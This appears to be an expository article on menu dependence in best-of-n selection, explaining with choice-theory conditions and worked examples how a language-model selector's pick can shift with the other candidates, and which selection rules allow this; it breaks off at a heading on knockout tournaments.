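# Menu dependence in best-of-n selection: when a language model's pick depends on the other candidates

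## How a system picks one answer from several samples

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A system gives the model the same prompt several times and returns one of the answers. The component that picks the answer is called the selector. It may be a fixed rule, such as taking the most common answer, or another language model acting as a judge. The user normally sees only the chosen answer.

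For example, a user asks whether to repair or replace an old boiler, and the model writes four replies, A, B, C and D. The selector picks A, so it ranks A above B. An engineer then replaces D with a new reply from the model, E, and runs the selector again. This time it picks B, although the question and the wording of A and B haven't changed. A switch to E would be easy to explain, since E might be the best reply. But the selector switched from A to B when the only change was the replacement of one losing reply with another.

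### From the prompt to the delivered answer

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, describe the standard setting, in which a language model (the generator) samples n candidate solutions to a question and a selection procedure returns one. In current systems n is often four, eight or ten, though some mathematics experiments go up to 64.

The generator writes each candidate one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token, it computes a score z for every entry in its vocabulary, and the sampling step turns those scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, so the model would write nearly the same answer every time and the selector would have little to choose between. A higher temperature gives the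 other tokens more probability, so the candidates vary more. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, drew four or eight candidates at a temperature of 1.0, choosing each token only from the most probable ones that together hold 95% of the probability. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, used a temperature of 0.6 for competition mathematics.

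The generator produces each candidate independently from the same prompt, without the other candidates in its input. The n candidates together form the menu. Duplicates count separately, so if two of four replies are identical, the menu still has four items.

The selector takes the prompt and the menu and returns one candidate, which the system delivers. Bhandari and colleagues write the whole process as a lottery in two stages. With their notation slightly simplified, the probability that the system delivers candidate a is

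P(a) = E[ Select(a | s, M) ]

where s is the prompt with whatever context comes with it, M is a randomly sampled menu, Select(a | s, M) is the probability that the selector picks a from that menu, and E averages over the menus that the generator might produce. Chance can enter at both stages. Bhandari and colleagues note that the selector may itself be random and that its choice may depend on the entire list of candidates. These are separate properties, and the boiler example could come from either. A selector that tossed a coin between A and B would switch in half of all pairs of runs, whatever else was on the menu, so a single reversal proves very little. Researchers have to repeat both decisions and compare the frequencies.

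### Why the menu changes from run to run

A user who sends the same prompt twice gets two sets of samples. Suppose the generator gives answers A and B with probability 0.2 each. A menu of four samples then contains A at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. It contains both A and B only about 31% of the time, so in most runs the selector doesn't choose between them.

That arithmetic suits short answers, such as a number or "yes", but long answers hardly ever recur word for word. If each token of a 200-token reply had a probability of 0.9, the chance of drawing the same reply again would be 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore have to stage the boiler experiment by storing the candidates and replacing one of them. In ordinary use, the whole menu changes at once. A user who gets a different answer on the second attempt cannot tell whether the earlier winner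 was missing from the new menu or whether the selector ranked it differently among the new candidates.

Developers accept this variability because a larger menu is more likely to contain a good answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use the term coverage for the fraction of problems on which at least one sample is correct. Coverage rises as the system draws more samples, but a deployed system has to return one answer, and its accuracy can be well below coverage. Toshniwal and colleagues drew 64 solutions from the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B for each of 256 competition problems. At least one solution was correct on 85.2% of the problems. The most common answer was correct on 68.4%, and the best selector in their comparison reached 73.4%. That selector therefore missed an available correct solution on about 12% of the problems. On about 15%, none of the 64 solutions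 was correct, so no selector could have helped.

### What each kind of selector knows about the other candidates

A pointwise selector scores each candidate separately and picks the one with the highest score. The score may come from a reward model, which is trained to output a number for quality, or from a general language model instructed to grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 and broke ties at random. GPT-5 graded each answer without access to the other three, which affected the pick only when the scores were compared. Scores assigned in isolation can be coarse. GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, so many of the picks depended on the random draw.

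Pairwise selectors compare two candidates at a time. Guan and Du run a knockout tournament with eight candidates and seven matches. In each match, five language-model verifiers each compare the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness. Because such judges tend to favour one position in the prompt, every verifier gets the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, a coin toss decides its vote. Each verifier receives the full text of both solutions but no information about the other six. Those six can still affect the outcome, because the bracket determines which opponents a candidate meets and when. Direct comparison produces fewer ties than grading each answer separately. When Landesberg put 7,000 pairs of answers to the same GPT-5 judge both ways, separate grades tied 59.8% of the pairs and direct comparison tied 3.9%.

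A listwise selector puts all the candidates into one prompt. The prompt that Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* is a few lines long and contains the problem, a numbered list of solutions, and an instruction to give the number of the best one. The judge's input therefore includes the whole menu, with the number of candidates, their order, and any repetition among them. The size of the menu is limited by how much text the model can handle. QwQ-32B can handle 40,960 tokens of prompt and response together, and beyond sixteen candidates the 2025 *GenSelect* experiments had to split the menu into groups and hold a further round among the winners. Within that limit, a single listwise call takes much less compute than a tournament, and Bhandari and colleagues chose it partly because pairwise tournaments took too much compute in their small-scale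 trials.

A vote over final answers needs no judge. The system extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. The rule ignores the reasoning that led to an answer and counts only how many candidates agree on it, so an answer's standing depends entirely on the other candidates. Voting works only where answers can match exactly. Two correct programs seldom have the same text, so Toshniwal and Ficek's team report majority votes for mathematics but not for code.

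A system may give each candidate its own score and still have used the other candidates to compute it, so the form of the output is a poor guide to the kind of selector. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) presents a verifier that processes all the candidates jointly and then scores each one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) also produce a score for each candidate, but the prompt contains two candidates side by side. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) write an independent score as f(x, q, c), where x is the situation, q the question and c the candidate. They write an interacting score as g(x, q, c, C), where C is the full set of candidates.

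For some questions, the selector needs C to choose correctly between A and B. Li and colleagues trained and tested models on choosing the tool with the median fee. If the fees are 10, 20 and 30, the right choice is 20. If a tool with a fee of 5 replaces the one with a fee of 30, the right choice becomes 10, even though the tools that cost 10 and 20 haven't changed. So a reversal like the one in the boiler example can be correct. The boiler question itself is different, because the user wants good advice and a rejected reply has no obvious bearing on which of the other two is better.

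### Where best-of-n selection is in use

Competition mathematics remains the standard testing ground because a program can check the delivered answer against a key. Guan and Du compared selectors on 150 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with GPT-5.2 generating eight candidates per problem. Accuracy was 66% for a vote, 68% for a reward model and about 83% for their knockout tournament. The choice of selector does not always matter this much. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which describes a winning entry in the AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, reports only modest gains over majority voting from a first attempt at prompting reasoning models to compare summaries of the solutions and select one.

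In programming, the selector is sometimes a person. When OpenAI added best-of-n to its coding agent Codex in 2025, it invited users to explore several solutions and pick the best approach, according to the announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a script that makes four attempts at a repair and chooses among them by objective criteria. Language models can also pick. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues had a small model write eight programs for each problem in the benchmark LiveCodeBench. A single program was correct 33% of the time, and the one picked by a larger listwise selector was correct 41% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 46%. Software vendors now package the technique for general use. Red Hat's *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*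 documents a library that generates several outputs from a model and returns the best according to a selection strategy.

Much of the work from 2026 concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. For agents, a candidate can be a complete attempt at a task. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent ten times on each of 361 desktop tasks, condensed each run into a short narrative, and had a judge choose among all ten narratives in one multiple-choice question. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 62.6% to 69.9%. Kwok and colleagues also select among complete attempts, but compare them in pairs, and report 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks performed in a computer terminal.

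A candidate can also be a single step. Bhandari and colleagues have the generator propose several commands at every turn, and a listwise selector picks the one to execute. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four candidates per turn, the pass rate of one generator rose from 73.3% to 77.9% and that of a weaker one from 47.5% to 52.8%, using roughly four to six times as many output tokens as the baseline. An attempt took about forty turns, each with its own menu and pick. Each executed command also changes the context from which the next menu is generated, so a different pick early on can change the rest of the attempt.

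Open-ended answers have no answer key, so the selector has to judge their quality itself. Landesberg's prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put questions to chatbots and vote on the answers. The pointwise judge captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick, as measured by reference scores for the same answers. Long research reports are even harder to judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted specific faults in copies of research agents' work and asked judges to find the original. The judges did worse when the original appeared with four to seven faulty versions than when it appeared with only one.

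When a system relies only on a judge's opinion, with no answer key to check it against, it is hard to notice from outside that the judge's preference between two answers changes with the other candidates. Researchers have started to test for this directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) changes the third answer in a set of three and tests whether a language-model judge's odds between the other two change. Does a selector's preference between two answers depend on which other answers the generator happened to produce, and which selection rules allow that? When is such dependence justified, and what does it mean for someone who asks the same question twice and expects the same answer?

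## What it means for a choice to depend on the menu

A consistent selector's pick can still change from run to run because the generator produces different candidates. If a judge always scores A above B but a run produces only B and C, the user may get B because A was missing. Menu dependence, by contrast, is a changed preference between two candidates that are both present, as in the boiler example, where A and B were on both menus.

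Economists and psychologists worked out conditions for consistent choice in the 1950s, with people in mind. The conditions carry over to selectors almost unchanged.

### Removing a loser

Take a deterministic selector, which always makes the same pick from the same menu, and write c(M) for its pick from menu M. The selector satisfies contraction consistency if, for every menu M and every smaller menu N drawn from it,

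c(M) ∈ N ⊆ M implies c(N) = c(M).

Removing losing candidates does not change the winner. Economists also call this Chernoff's condition or Sen's property alpha. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) calls it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name also used for a condition on probabilities and for one on voting.

A selector that picks the candidate with the highest fixed score always satisfies the condition. If a wins on M, it has the highest score on M. Every candidate on N is also on M, so a has the highest score on N and wins there too. The proof relies only on each candidate having the same score on every menu and no two scores being tied.

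The converse also holds. As Rubinstein and Salant state, a selector satisfies the condition exactly when some fixed ranking accounts for all its picks. The ranking places a above b if a wins on the two-candidate menu {a, b}. If a wins on a larger menu, it must still win after we remove everything except a and one rival, so a ranks above each of its rivals. The ranking cannot run in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a, because some candidate has to win on {a, b, c} and would then rank above both of the others.

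The weak axiom of revealed preference applies to any two menus, even if neither contains the other. If the selector picks a from a menu that includes b, it must never pick b from a menu that includes a. For selectors that pick a single candidate, this is equivalent to contraction consistency. Suppose the selector picks a from one menu and b from another, and both menus include a and b. Contraction consistency would then require it to pick both from {a, b}, which a single-pick selector can't do. Conversely, if removing losing candidates changes the pick from a to b, the selector has picked a when b was available and b when a was available, which violates the weak axiom.

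The boiler selector violates the weak axiom because it picked A from {A, B, C, D} and B from {A, B, C, E}. It also violates contraction consistency, which takes one more step to show. Under that condition, removing D from the first menu should leave A as the winner of {A, B, C}, and removing E from the second should leave B as the winner of the same menu. A and B cannot both win, so at least one of the removals must change the winner.

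An engineer can test for menu dependence by deleting one losing candidate from a menu and running the selector again on the rest. A menu of four allows three such tests, one for each losing candidate. If the winner changes and the selector is deterministic, no fixed ranking of the candidates can explain its picks. Deleting the winner is uninformative because the pick has to change. An unchanged winner is weaker evidence than a changed one, since a selector that makes the same pick in all three tests might still contradict it when only two candidates remain.

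When a random draw decides between candidates with the same score, as it often did with Landesberg's pointwise judge, the pick can change after a deletion even if the scores don't. One remedy is to compare the whole set of top-scoring candidates before and after the deletion. For rules that return sets, however, the weak axiom is stricter than contraction consistency. Suppose a rule returns both a and b when they are the only candidates, but returns only a when c is added. The rule satisfies contraction consistency because a is still chosen after c is removed, but it violates the weak axiom because adding c breaks the tie between a and b.

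### Constant odds

Many selectors are random by design, for instance a language-model judge that samples its verdict at a temperature above zero. For these, write P(a, M) for the probability that the selector picks a from menu M. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the standard consistency condition in the late 1950s. Under Luce's choice axiom, in its most familiar form, every candidate x has a fixed positive strength v(x), and

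P(a, M) = v(a) / Σ v(x), with the sum running over every x in M.

If three candidates have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the selector picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the third is removed, it picks the other two 67% and 33% of the time. Both shares have grown, but it still picks the first twice as often as the second.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state the axiom as P(a, M) = P(a, N) × P(N, M), where N is a smaller menu within M that contains a. The probability of picking a from M is the probability of picking a when only N is on offer, multiplied by the probability that the pick from M falls somewhere in N. When every candidate has some chance of winning, this is equivalent to the formula with strengths.

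It is also equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, in Luce's sense. IIA requires that for any two menus M and N that both contain a and b,

P(a, M) / P(b, M) = P(a, N) / P(b, N).

If choices follow from strengths, the odds between a and b are v(a)/v(b) on every menu, because the sum cancels. Conversely, if the odds are constant, we can choose any reference candidate r and define v(x) as the odds of x against r. Adding r to a menu leaves the odds between a and b unchanged, and on the enlarged menu those odds are v(a)/v(b). Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* that assuming IIA means assuming that scores belonging to the individual items determine the choices.

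A test of IIA needs probabilities from at least two menus, because those from a single menu can never violate it. A listwise judge that answers with a candidate's number computes token probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), which has the form of Luce's formula with strengths v = exp(z/T). But the judge's prompt contains the whole menu, so the score z for candidate 1 may change when candidate 4 changes. IIA fails only if the strengths differ between menus.

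A weaker condition, regularity, requires that adding an option never raises the probability of one that was already there. IIA implies regularity when every candidate has some chance of winning, because a new candidate increases the sum in Luce's formula and so reduces each existing candidate's share. Regularity doesn't imply IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper on learning from human preferences, describes a population that is half dog lovers and half cat lovers. When the options are "dog" and "cat", the population chooses each half the time. When "feline" is added, "dog" is still chosen half the time, and "cat" and "feline" are each chosen a quarter of the time. Neither original option has become more likely, so regularity holds, but the odds of "dog" against "cat" have risen from 1 to 2, so IIA fails.

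Each group in that example keeps the same preference between dogs and cats. Corrêa and colleagues point out more generally that a mixture of populations can break IIA even if each population satisfies it. The same could happen in a system that sends each request to one of two judges at random. The system's overall odds could shift with the menu even if neither judge's odds did, so an engineer looking for the cause has to test each judge separately.

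Even when regularity holds, adding a candidate can also change which of the existing candidates is the most probable, and so change what a system that always delivers the most probable one will pick. Suppose 55% of the population were cat lovers. With only "cat" and "dog" on offer, "cat" would win by 55% to 45%. Adding "feline" would split the cat lovers' share, leaving "cat" and "feline" with 27.5% each and "dog" in the lead with 45%. This could not happen under IIA, because the odds between any two candidates would be the same on every menu, and so would their order.

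The conditions for random selectors correspond to those for deterministic selectors. If every probability is 0 or 1, regularity is the same as contraction consistency, since a candidate that wins with probability 1 must keep that probability when a losing candidate is removed. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved a closer connection between Luce's axiom and the weak axiom. A selector satisfies the form of Luce's axiom that allows zero probabilities exactly when it acts as if it first keeps the candidates that come top under a fixed ranking, then draws one of them using Luce's formula. A pointwise judge with stable grades and a random draw among the top scorers fits that description, so its picks can vary a great deal from run to run without any menu dependence.

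### How far the odds move

Researchers usually report changes in odds on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a against b are

L = ln( P(a, M) / P(b, M) ).

A value of zero means the two are equally likely, and swapping a and b reverses the sign. L uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and adding 0.69 nats doubles them. The log-odds shift is the value of L on one menu minus its value on another, and IIA requires it to be zero. A shift of 0.2 nats turns a 50:50 split into 55:45.

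*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI, shows how the conditions work in practice. Johnson put questions from the World Values Survey to language models and recorded the probability of each answer. The probabilities were unstable when one answer option was missing. Johnson illustrates this with the question "How important is family in your life?" With "not at all important" among the options, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that option, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the missing answer had received very little probability.

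The odds between the two remaining answers fall from 84/7 = 12 to 75/15 = 5. The log-odds fall from 2.48 to 1.61, a shift of about −0.88 nats, so IIA fails. Regularity also fails, because it requires that removing a competitor not lower the probability of "very important", which fell by nine percentage points. "Very important" is still by far the most probable answer both times, so a system that returned the top answer would pass the removal test on this question, and users would see the same answer. A system that sampled from the probabilities would return "not very important" about twice as often as before.

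The pick between two leading candidates reverses only if the shift is larger than the initial gap between them. In the survey example, that gap was 2.48 nats, nearly three times the shift. Picks should therefore change mostly when the leading candidates are close.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found this pattern in Jev, a model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev classifies texts rather than selecting among sampled answers, but the same measurement can be applied to best-of-n selection. For each of 1,000 customer messages to a bank, the team asked Jev to choose between the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third label. They classed 319 messages as contested because both original labels had received at least 5% in an earlier run with the full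 set of labels. Adding an unrelated label, a random one, or one similar to either original changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of all messages and in 14–16% of the contested ones. The contested messages, about a third of the total, therefore accounted for most of the changes. These rates include changes that chance variation between calls would have caused without the third label.

The odds changed on more items than the picks did. Even a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability when added to the banking labels typically shifted the log-odds on contested items by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. Counting only changed picks would miss most of these shifts. But if a system delivers only its top choice, users see a difference only when the pick changes.

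### Effects that resemble menu dependence

Deleting a candidate from a prompt also moves the later candidates up a place and, if they are numbered, changes their numbers. A selector that favours early positions may then switch its pick for reasons unrelated to the content of the deleted candidate.

Order effects can occur without menu dependence. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a rule called satisficing, which takes the first satisfactory option on a list, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Deleting a loser while keeping the rest in order never changes this rule's pick, but reversing the list often does. To separate the two effects, Rajput and colleagues gave Jev the three options in all six possible orders. They averaged over matched pairs of orders, with the correct label before its rival in one and after it in the other.

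A preference for a label, such as the letter A or the number 1, needs a similar control. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a standard one, reassigning the answers to different letters and averaging over the arrangements. If a model favours a letter, that letter should do well whichever answer it carries. Because the letters stayed in alphabetical order, this control cannot distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for whatever comes first, but it does remove both from the estimate of how much the model favours each answer. Option names can matter as well. Rajput and colleagues replaced them with neutral ones such as "Option 37", moved the original wording into a description, and found shifts that were just as large or larger.

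Run-to-run noise is harder to remove, because it makes every measured shift look bigger. Two identical calls to Jev typically returned different probabilities. A naive comparison of two menus would therefore find a shift even if the menu had no effect. Rajput and colleagues measured every menu twice and computed

y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where ΔL is the log-odds shift between the three-option and two-option menus, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between the repeat measurements of each. Suppose that the true shift is δ and that independent noise adds variances σ₃² and σ₂² to the two measurements. Then ΔL² averages δ² + σ₃² + σ₂². The squared difference between two repeats averages twice the variance of one, so the subtracted term averages σ₃² + σ₂², and y averages δ². For the added news topic, the noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, not much smaller than the shift of 0.20 to 0.23 nats that remained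 once the noise had been removed.

Cyclic preferences can make a selector fail the removal test even though its judgement of each pair never changes. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a traveller who first rules out any resort if another has more stars and a lower price, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Resort b rules out resort c at the first step. Between the other pairs, the traveller prefers a to b and c to a. With all three on offer, b eliminates c, and a then beats b. Without b, the traveller picks c over a. Removing a loser has changed the winner, so contraction consistency fails and the final pick depends on the menu. The traveller preferred c to a throughout, but the presence of b prevented that comparison. An engineer who finds a reversal can check for this cause by running the selector on every pair of candidates. A cycle among the pairs guarantees that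 some removal will change the winner. The remedy would then be to change how the system combines its comparisons, since the comparisons themselves did not depend on the menu.

### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, applies to procedures that combine several people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains it by comparing two sets of ballots over the same candidates. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB in one scenario, and BAC, CAB and BCA in another. Every voter has moved B, but the first still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A. Arrow's condition requires the collective ranking of A and C to be the same in both scenarios. Luce's condition instead concerns changes to the set of candidates.

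Arrow's illustration encouraged the confusion. Arrow described a candidate who dies after polling, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is natural to suppose the death shortens the list of available candidates and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. The example therefore concerns removing an option, and scholars still disagree over whether Arrow mixed up two conditions. Luce described the choice axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. The proof by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues supports Luce on one reading, because it links the choice axiom to the weak axiom, which Arrow also wrote about, but not to the voting condition.

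A procedure can satisfy either condition and fail the other. Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's condition, because the comparison of A with C uses only the voters' opinions of A and C. But with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB it produces a cycle, so no way of picking a single winner from each menu can respect the majorities and pass the removal test. Suppose instead that several verifiers rank four candidates, and that the system awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for each ranking, stores the totals, and always delivers the available candidate with the most points. This system passes the removal test because the stored totals never change. It fails Arrow's condition because a verifier who moves C from below both A and B to a place between them widens the points gap between A and B without changing its opinion of either. To find this failure, an engineer would have to keep the same candidates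 and change how the verifiers rank them, since deleting candidates would never expose it.

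## Which selection rules can reverse a choice

A system can switch its pick from candidate A to candidate B when the menu changes, even if its judge's verdicts stay the same. The judge supplies scores, similarities or pairwise comparisons, and a selection rule turns them into one pick. The examples below keep every judgment fixed and change only the menu, so any reversal comes from the rule. Listwise prompts come last because they have no separate judgments to keep fixed.

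### Highest score

A selector that picks the highest fixed score passes the removal test, so no third candidate can reverse its choice between A and B.

Ties are the exception, and coarse grading makes them common. In Landesberg's test with four answers per prompt, at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so a random draw nearly always decided the pick. The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of the prompts, not far above the 25% or so expected from choosing at random among all four. One of Guan and Du's baselines also grades coarsely. Five verifiers each approve or reject each candidate on its own, and the candidate with the most approvals wins, so there are only six possible totals for eight candidates.

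Even with a fixed random seed, the pick can switch between tied candidates when the menu changes. Suppose the software always draws 0.4 and divides the interval from 0 to 1 equally among the tied candidates, in list order. If only A and B are tied, A has the interval from 0 to 0.5 and wins. If C joins the tie, A's interval ends at 0.33 and B wins. Breaking ties by a fixed property of the answer, such as its length, would avoid the switch unless the lengths were also equal.

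The rule also loses its immunity if the system scores several criteria and rescales each one within the batch. The usual formula is

rescaled score = (score − lowest on the menu) / (highest on the menu − lowest on the menu),

which gives the best candidate on each criterion 1 and the worst 0. Developers do this to put criteria with different ranges on a common scale before adding them up. Suppose A scores 10 and 4 on two criteria, and B scores 6 and 7. The table shows their totals after a third candidate joins them.

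| Candidate | Raw scores | Total if (0, 4) joins | Total if (6, 0) joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4 | 1 + 0 = 1.00 | 1 + 0.57 = 1.57 |
| B | 6, 7 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.60 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| Third candidate | as shown | 0 | 0 |

A leads B by four points on the first criterion, and B leads A by three on the second. The newcomer with 0 on the first criterion widens that criterion's range from four points to ten, which shrinks A's rescaled lead from 1 to 0.4, so B wins. The other newcomer widens the second criterion's range from three points to seven, which shrinks B's rescaled lead from 1 to 0.43, so A wins. Neither newcomer outscores A or B on any criterion. With the raw scores, A would win 14 to 13 every time.

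Under other ways of rescaling, different candidates can reverse the choice. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) describes simple additive weighting, which divides each score by the best score on the menu for that criterion. A newcomer then affects the other candidates' scores only if it sets a new maximum. Neither newcomer in the table does, so B beats A by 1.60 to 1.57 with either of them on the menu. But a candidate with scores of 0 and 14 doubles the maximum on the second criterion. A then wins with 1.29 against 1.10 for B, and the newcomer comes last with 1.00.

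Developers use batch-dependent scores to train models on groups of sampled outputs. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that ranks lists of items. The system rescales each objective within the group by the formula above, raises very low values to a small positive floor, and combines the results with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights and a floor of 0.01, A and B would switch order as they do in the table.

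*MatrixReward* (2026) scores open-ended answers on several rubric items. It divides each item's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, then measures how far each answer lies from the best values in the batch (D⁺) and from the worst (D⁻). The quality score is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻). With equal weights on both criteria, this formula reverses the choice in the example in the opposite direction. A wins by 0.72 to 0.64 when (0, 4) joins, and B wins by 0.74 to 0.61 when (6, 0) joins. The score rises with distance from the worst values, so a newcomer with 0 on the first criterion helps A most, because A scores highest on that criterion. These two systems use their scores as training rewards, but the same formulas would cause the same reversals in a best-of-n selector. An engineer can prevent them by setting the scale in advance, for example from a fixed set of earlier answers.

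### Majority vote

Suppose five samples give the final answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15. The vote picks 12 by three to two. Adding a sample that answers 20 doesn't change that count, and neither would adding ten more samples with ten other new answers. But two more samples that answer 15 would make 15 the winner by four to three. Only more samples that answer 12 or 15 can change the order of those two answers.

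Copies also explain why a vote can fail the removal test. The system delivers only one of the three candidates with the answer 12, so the other two count as losing candidates. If an engineer deletes both, 15 wins by two to one. Copies may deserve this influence, since agreement among independent samples can be a sign that an answer is correct.

A weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates that share an answer. Toshniwal and colleagues found that this worked better with their reward model than picking the single highest score. But unlike the highest-score rule, a weighted vote can let an added low-scoring candidate reverse the choice between two existing answers. If one candidate answers 12 with a score of 0.9 and two answer 15 with scores of 0.4 each, 12 wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Adding a candidate that answers 15 with a score of only 0.2 raises that answer's total to 1.0, so 15 wins. Scoring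 each candidate in isolation therefore doesn't rule out menu dependence if the system then combines the scores.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method with a long history in machine translation, replaces the exact matches of a vote with degrees of similarity. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) gives the rule as

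pick the h in H that maximises (1/|R|) Σ u(h, r), with the sum running over every r in R.

Here H is the list of candidates, R is a list of reference texts, and u(h, r) measures how well h agrees with r. Ideally people would write the references, but a system has no such answers for a new prompt, so it uses samples from the model instead. Usually the same samples serve as both candidates and references, and the winner is then the candidate that most resembles the rest. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this candidate the medoid, the most central member of the set.

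In an example with four candidates, the similarity is 0.5 between a and b, 0.8 between a and c, 0.3 between b and c, 0.3 between a and d, and 0.8 between b and d. On the menu {a, b, c}, a has a total similarity of 1.3 to the others, c has 1.1 and b has 0.8, so a wins. On {a, b, d}, b has 1.3, d has 1.1 and a has 0.8, so b wins. As in the boiler example, replacing one losing reply with another changes the winner, even though the similarity between a and b stays at 0.5.

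A majority vote is the special case in which u is 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. A sample with a new answer then has zero similarity to both leading answers, so it adds nothing to either. With graded similarity, the new sample is usually more similar to one of them, which shifts the choice towards that answer.

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) distinguishes an evidence set, which should cover a large and representative part of the possible outputs, from a hypothesis set, which should contain only good candidates. If the evidence set stays the same, each candidate's score, its average similarity to that set, is fixed, so adding or removing candidates can't reverse a choice. A system that draws new evidence for every run could still reverse a choice, because a different sample would change the scores.

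Using more references makes a reversal less likely. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain assumptions, minimum Bayes risk decoding approaches the best possible choice at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of references. Four times as many references would halve the bound on the shortfall. The influence of a single reference falls faster. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of n references changes the gap between two candidates' average similarities by at most 2/n. This limit is 0.5 for a menu of four but about 0.03 for a menu of 64, where a single replacement can reverse only a close decision.

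### Average win rate

Pairwise judging leaves the system with a set of match results instead of a score for each candidate. In a round robin the judge compares every pair, and the system can pick the candidate with the highest average win rate. Suppose a judge that samples its verdicts prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. With only A and B on the menu, A wins. If C joins them, the averages are

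A: (0.60 + 0.55)/2 = 0.575,
B: (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65,
C: (0.45 + 0.10)/2 = 0.275.

B now wins, although A beats each of the others more often than not. B leads because it beats the weakest candidate by a large margin.

Counting matches won, whatever the margin, avoids this reversal. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes such a system for choosing among translations and traces the idea to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. A candidate scores 1 for each rival it beats, −1 for each it loses to and 0 for each it ties with. In the example, A would get 2, B would get 0 and C would get −2. This method, also known as Copeland's rule, cannot reverse a choice if there are no ties and no cycles, because one candidate then beats all the others on any menu.

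Ties can reverse a choice even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B but ties with C, D and E, while B beats all three. A wins when only A and B are on the menu, but on the full menu A has 1 point and B has 2. This reversal takes three candidates that tie with A and lose to B, whereas one added candidate can break a tie. If A and B tie, adding a candidate C that loses to A and ties with B makes A the winner.

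*Joint Consistency* (2026) lists two more ways to turn comparisons into a ranking. Elo ratings change after each match, so their final values can depend on the order of the matches. The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength v and sets the probability that i beats j at v(i)/(v(i) + v(j)), which is Luce's formula for a menu of two. Fitting the model to a round robin still leaves the reversal in the example, because the best-fitting strengths make each candidate's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. When every pair has met equally often, the strengths therefore rank the candidates in the same order as their average win rates, with B on top.

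The example depends on an unusual set of win rates. A beats B and B beats C by a wide margin, but A beats C only 55% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Under this condition, a candidate that beats another more often than not also does at least as well against every third candidate, so selecting by average win rate cannot reverse the pair. A judge that compared fixed scores, each with independent noise from the same distribution, would satisfy this condition.

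### Knockout tournaments

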